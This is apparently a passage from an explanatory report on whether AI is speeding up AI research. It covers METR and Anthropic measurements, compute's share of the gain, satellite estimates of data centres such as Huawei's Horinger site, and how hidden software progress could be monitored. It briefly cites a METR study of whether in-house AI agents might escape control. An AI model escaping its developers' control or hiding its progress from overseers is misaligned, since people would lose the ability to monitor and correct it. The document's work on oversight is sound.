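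Trials in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. In a second study, METR (2026) found that developers were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The heaviest users of AI may not have taken part. METR therefore thinks the effect it measured is probably a lower bound. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

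In a broader survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Their memories of 2025 may be unreliable, but the gap between speed and value supports Kwa's worry about code of little use.

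### Research with a fixed goal

Standard tasks avoid some of these problems because their results do not depend on anyone's opinion. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Using only software changes, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

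Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and cautions against expecting real training runs to speed up as much. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already made most of the easy improvements, the AI agents largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each further 1% speedup. If that cost stayed constant, doubling the speed would take about 70 such steps, or about $175,000.

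The speedrun is the better guide to a software loop on fixed hardware because each round of such a loop has to improve code that earlier rounds have already improved. In METR's single run, mid-2026 agents could not keep making such improvements, even on a very small model.

Anthropic also tried a more open-ended problem, in which a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one each method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, a difficulty human researchers also have with small experiments.

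Choosing what to try next is probably the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement was improving quickly, but in the spring of 2026 it was still some way behind that of a good researcher at their best.

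### How much of the speed-up needed more hardware?

Anthropic added hardware throughout this period, and its spending on computing rose about fourfold a year. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the measured acceleration, but a company also uses chips to run experiments and AI workers. The acceleration could therefore depend on additional chips even if training runs grew no faster.

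Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research compute probably rises as AI makes researchers more productive. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute. Suppose labour and research compute both become K times as large. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Counted in doublings, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from research compute. METR's 80% then splits into 44% for AI labour and 36% for research compute, and the remaining 20% has other causes.

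Tadepalli infers the extra hardware from what a sensible company would do, without direct records of what Anthropic did. He also assumes that the price of computing power stays steady as the company buys more. If the price rises steeply, the company will buy less, and AI labour deserves more of the credit for the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that the cost of extra computing would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. It also mentions a researcher interviewed by METR who was now limited by ideas and computing power rather than code.

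METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole gain, even though much of it would not have happened without the chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI triples labour productivity, software progress becomes 3 times as fast if research compute also triples, but only 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. The 1.8 figure is the relevant one for the software loop.

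A fully fixed stock of hardware would be an even harder test, because it would also remove the growth in computing power that companies had before AI began to help. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold. To replace that growth on fixed hardware, AI would have to multiply labour productivity by about 2.5 every year before it produced any acceleration. Training runs would also stop growing.

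The absence of a bottleneck in the coming year has a similar explanation. Anthropic can keep adding hardware because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading laboratories still use only part of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic can also pay for the hardware. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Better models increase revenue, which pays for more hardware, and this feedback loop depends on chip factories and power stations.

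Companies with little hardware offer a partial test of whether AI labour alone can speed up AI development. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If AI labour alone were enough, such companies should also speed up once they have good coding agents. But they can also improve by training on the output of stronger models, so a faster pace would not show that they had found the improvements themselves.

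The clearest evidence would come from a period in which a company's AI workers became much more productive while its hardware for training, experiments and running those workers stayed the same. A chip shortage could create such a period, or a company could deliberately fix one research team's hardware budget. If each equal-sized improvement then took less time than the one before, the software loop would be accelerating without more hardware. If the pace of improvement rose once and then faded, AI would have provided only a one-time gain. If the pace rose again whenever new chips arrived, hardware would be the limit. Anthropic's benchmark scores cannot distinguish these cases, because its AI and its hardware improved together.

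## What outsiders can see: construction sites and hidden software progress

Anyone who buys satellite images can watch a company build a data centre, but few people outside the company can tell how fast its software is improving. Governments, rivals and the public would therefore get much more warning of a broad technology loop than of a narrow software loop.

### Estimating computing power from a roof

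An AI data centre turns its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database that relies on this. The database began with 13 large US sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered to customers by then. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

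Epoch AI's researchers find data centre sites through news reports, company announcements and older databases, and sometimes by chance, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's. Free satellite images are coarse but frequent, so they show roughly when builders cleared the land and put up the walls. Sharper commercial images show the rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

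Permits provide some information that the images don't. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Local tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can add more detail.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers turn cooling equipment into an estimate of IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves can draw:

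IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

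The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

A common Nvidia system has an overhead of 1.74, meaning that for every watt the AI chips use, memory, networking and other hardware use another 0.74 watts. Epoch AI then converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

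### Huawei's site at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers use over ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space. That left four buildings with a combined IT power of 286 megawatts.

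Three of the four appeared to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power in use at 170 megawatts.

No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's estimated sales about four months before each building opened, which gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the newer chips match about 80,000 H100s and the whole site about 81,000. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

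The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth as much as Colossus 2.

Estimates of power are more reliable than estimates of computing. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the expected value where other evidence was available, although the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

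### How far ahead construction shows

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. The database includes a planned site only after work has started, so it rarely extends more than two or three years ahead. At Horinger, Epoch AI expects 351 megawatts by early 2028, roughly the capacity of the four finished buildings plus one more. Its notes on an August 2026 image list another building under construction.

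Such forecasts can be fairly accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Cottier and Bye's comparison a year later implies the site had reached about 1.1 million, about a fifth short with a few weeks of the year left.

But construction shows only part of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028, the Nebraska site's IT power will grow 1.7-fold, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing power grows 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the increase in computing power would come from newer chips that do more computation per watt, an improvement that satellite images cannot show.

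Chip sales help fill this gap. Epoch AI usually assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold, so sales give much less warning than construction. But sales include chips in places nobody has found. Epoch AI compared total sales with the sites on its map and found that the map probably leaves out about half of the world's AI computing. Production estimates also allow comparisons between countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

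Data centres are harder to observe in some countries than in others. Published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Most of the original documents are in Chinese, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 individual facilities and estimated China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts, which includes data centres not used for AI.

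### Telling a broad loop from a building boom

More data centres show that companies are spending more on AI, but human workers and ordinary investment can account for the present boom, so it is not evidence that AI is speeding up construction. Evidence of a broad technology loop would have to come from changes in how things are produced.

The most direct sign that the broad technology loop is speeding up would be shorter build times. Outsiders can measure these without the owner's help, because satellite images show when land was cleared and when the first signs of operation appeared. If the typical build time fell from two years to six months while the number of sites grew, the drop would be hard to explain without a change in how people or machines build. A single record-breaking site like Colossus would not be enough to show such a change.

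Outsiders could also watch robot production. Precision gears are already scarce, so gear makers would have to build new factories before robot output could reach the millions, and that construction would give some warning.

Orders for gas turbines and requests for grid connections also come years before the electricity is available, but many of these projects will never go ahead. Economic growth is the last sign to appear. By the time world output had doubled in four years, as in Christiano's test of a slow takeoff, the factories responsible would have been visible for a long time.

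### Why software progress stays hidden

Product launches can give outsiders a late or incomplete picture of AI progress, because a company can use a new model for research long before customers hear of it, and some models never reach customers. Anthropic's chart of code written per employee marks the date when staff gained access to Mythos Preview separately from its release date. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system, called Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release.

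A company can also move computing power from customers to research without changing anything at the data centre. If, for example, it cuts the share of its chips serving customers from 60% to 20%, the share used for research doubles from 40% to 80%, while the same buildings draw about the same power. Customers might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, but a popular product could equally cause these.

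Better algorithms are even harder to observe, because they may exist only in code and in the minds of a few people. An AI company has strong reasons to keep a better training method secret and can do so with little difficulty, whereas a factory owner cannot stop others from photographing the roof.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much stays hidden even when a company invites outsiders in. METR could publish its broad conclusions, including its estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up.

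Outsiders would need those figures to judge whether a software loop is under way. Estimates of r, the returns to research, depend on how fast algorithms improve, and evidence about bottlenecks helps show whether the loop needs more hardware. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The reason is plausible, and it will become stronger as AI research speeds up, because a discovery that saves a competitor months is worth more when each month brings more progress.

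But full publication would not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

Secrecy was less of a problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about the speed of research is probably more sensitive because it is more useful to competitors.

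### Clues that do reach the public

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss, which they had previously kept private. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's chart. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that laboratories rarely share such data. Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to set common limits, which each company would agree not to cross until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

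A loss curve has two weaknesses as a way to detect a software loop. It falls whether a company uses more chips or finds better algorithms, so outsiders would need to know the computing power behind each point to separate the two. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. If reinforcement learning caused the faster progress of 2024 and 2025, as one explanation holds, a loss curve would not have shown the change.

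Published discoveries are another clue, and outsiders can count them. In August 2026, METR released an analysis by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of whether language models had increased the rate of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. However, companies choose when to announce their discoveries and may not announce the ones that improve their own AI.

Revenue figures can also mislead. Todd observes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate therefore rises each year as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's own growth rate does.

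### What companies could report

Drexler suggested watching how much of AI research has been automated, because in his model that automation causes the acceleration and no self-rewriting machine is required. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation and says who should collect them. The table lists the metrics most relevant to a software loop.

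| Measure | What a rise or fall might indicate | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How computing power is divided between uses | A shift from customers to research | Companies, in confidence to governments; outside groups can make rough estimates |
| Share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of people | AI is replacing research staff | Companies, in confidence to governments |
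| Number of researchers | The same, if progress continues with fewer people | Companies; outside groups can estimate it from public sources |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have handed over | Companies, using time-tracking software that outside groups could build |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People are leaving the direction of research to AI | Companies, in confidence to governments |

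No single measure is enough to show that AI is automating research. The equipment share of spending would also rise if chips became more expensive, and the number of researchers could fall because investors had become cautious. If the equipment share rose and the number of researchers fell while progress sped up, automation would be the more likely explanation.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could also hide a takeoff in one company. If five companies used equal amounts of computing for AI research and one tripled its use, the total would rise by only 40%, and a government would need the separate figures to see which company had changed.

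Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down much further. The official US survey of occupations describes a computer scientist's tasks too vaguely to be useful here, so Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks done at leading AI companies, such as watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings would show how much of the job AI had taken over and which parts remained.

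Epoch AI based the ratings on its judgement, largely from outside the companies. Better ratings would require researchers at those companies to report how much AI helps with each task, or the companies to sort their records of internal AI use by task. Epoch AI also warns that future AI might do research in ways that no longer resemble the tasks on the list. For instance, an AI that shares its results directly with other AIs may never need to write a memo.

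An average rating could also hide the tasks that matter most. If 57 of 60 tasks were at 5 and the other three at 2, the average would be 4.85, but research would still have to wait for people to do their part of those three. Progress might jump when AI mastered them, but the average would rise by only 0.15, so the lowest ratings would give a better warning.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can see some of this information without making it public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes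 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR had such access at Anthropic between August and October. It learned when each internal model became available to most employees, which let it plot unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The unreleased models made the lasting acceleration clear. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

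However, METR worked from documents and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect METR's future access.

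These arrangements depend on each company's consent, which it could withdraw just when its research started to accelerate. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A subpoena could make the government less dependent on the company's goodwill. It would not require publishing the report, so it could also address Anthropic's concern about competitors.

Without such access, even well-informed readers may find it hard to judge a company's assurances. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. In its review, METR noted that the public could not examine any of this evidence and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

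### Years of warning or months

The table compares how far in advance each sign might appear before the change it points to. The chip factory figure is the usual planning and building time given earlier.

| Sign | Who can see it | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| A new advanced chip factory | Anyone, once construction starts | Up to 4 to 5 years before it produces chips |
| A new gigawatt data centre | Anyone with satellite images | 1 to 3.6 years before it reaches a gigawatt |
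| Chip sales | Analysts, from company accounts and estimates | 3 to 4 months before the chips start work |
| Growing automation of AI research | Company staff and assessors, and the public if the company reports it | Perhaps a year, if the trend continues |
| A much better internal model | Company staff and assessors | Possibly none for the public |

The year in the fourth row comes from an extrapolation by Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes. If the trend in Anthropic's internal data continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is a much longer warning than the public would get by waiting for a surprising new product, but it is a warning only of automation. The trend cannot show whether progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on r and on the need for hardware.

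Reporting delays shorten any warning. Anthropic's August risk report came out 30 days after the period it covered, and METR's review followed in November, 16 weeks after that period ended. Neither delay matters much for a chip factory that takes four years to build. But in the central case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software efficiency at first doubles every 11 days, so it would double two or three times before a report with a 30-day delay came out.

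Outsiders would have to wait even longer to learn whether progress was accelerating. One or two fast improvements could come from luck or a new training method, so outsiders would need to see several in a row, each taking less time than the last. By then, much of a software explosion could be over.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Outsiders can list many of the places where a software loop could run and estimate how much hardware it would have, even if the loop itself is secret. An AI company that wanted to run millions of AI researchers would need a large share of the chips in the world's biggest data centres, which are the easiest to find.

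Satellite images of construction sites help most if software research needs growing hardware. In that case, a company with no new data centres under construction could not accelerate for long, so the images would give a rough upper limit on its progress. If research can keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips, a software explosion could happen without any visible construction.

Even the upper limit is uncertain, because some capacity is hidden. Data centres below 100 megawatts attract little attention, but Epoch AI warns that many of them could add up to significant computing capacity. Companies also rent computing capacity from one another, often under secret agreements. The Omaha site's owner, location and approximate power are known, but Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of it as speculative.

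Parts of the broad loop are hidden too. Chip designs and robot control software are as easy to keep secret as training methods, and a factory that changes its product may look the same from above. The public also learns about construction only if someone pays to collect the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to companies rather than publishing it, while Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret satellite images.

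The most useful fact outsiders lack is how each large data centre is used. They can tell from images and permits that a site has enough power for a million chips, but only the owner and its tenants know how many of those chips are serving customers and how many are running experiments or automated researchers. If companies reported this split to a government every month, officials could notice a large shift towards research even if the buildings looked the same.
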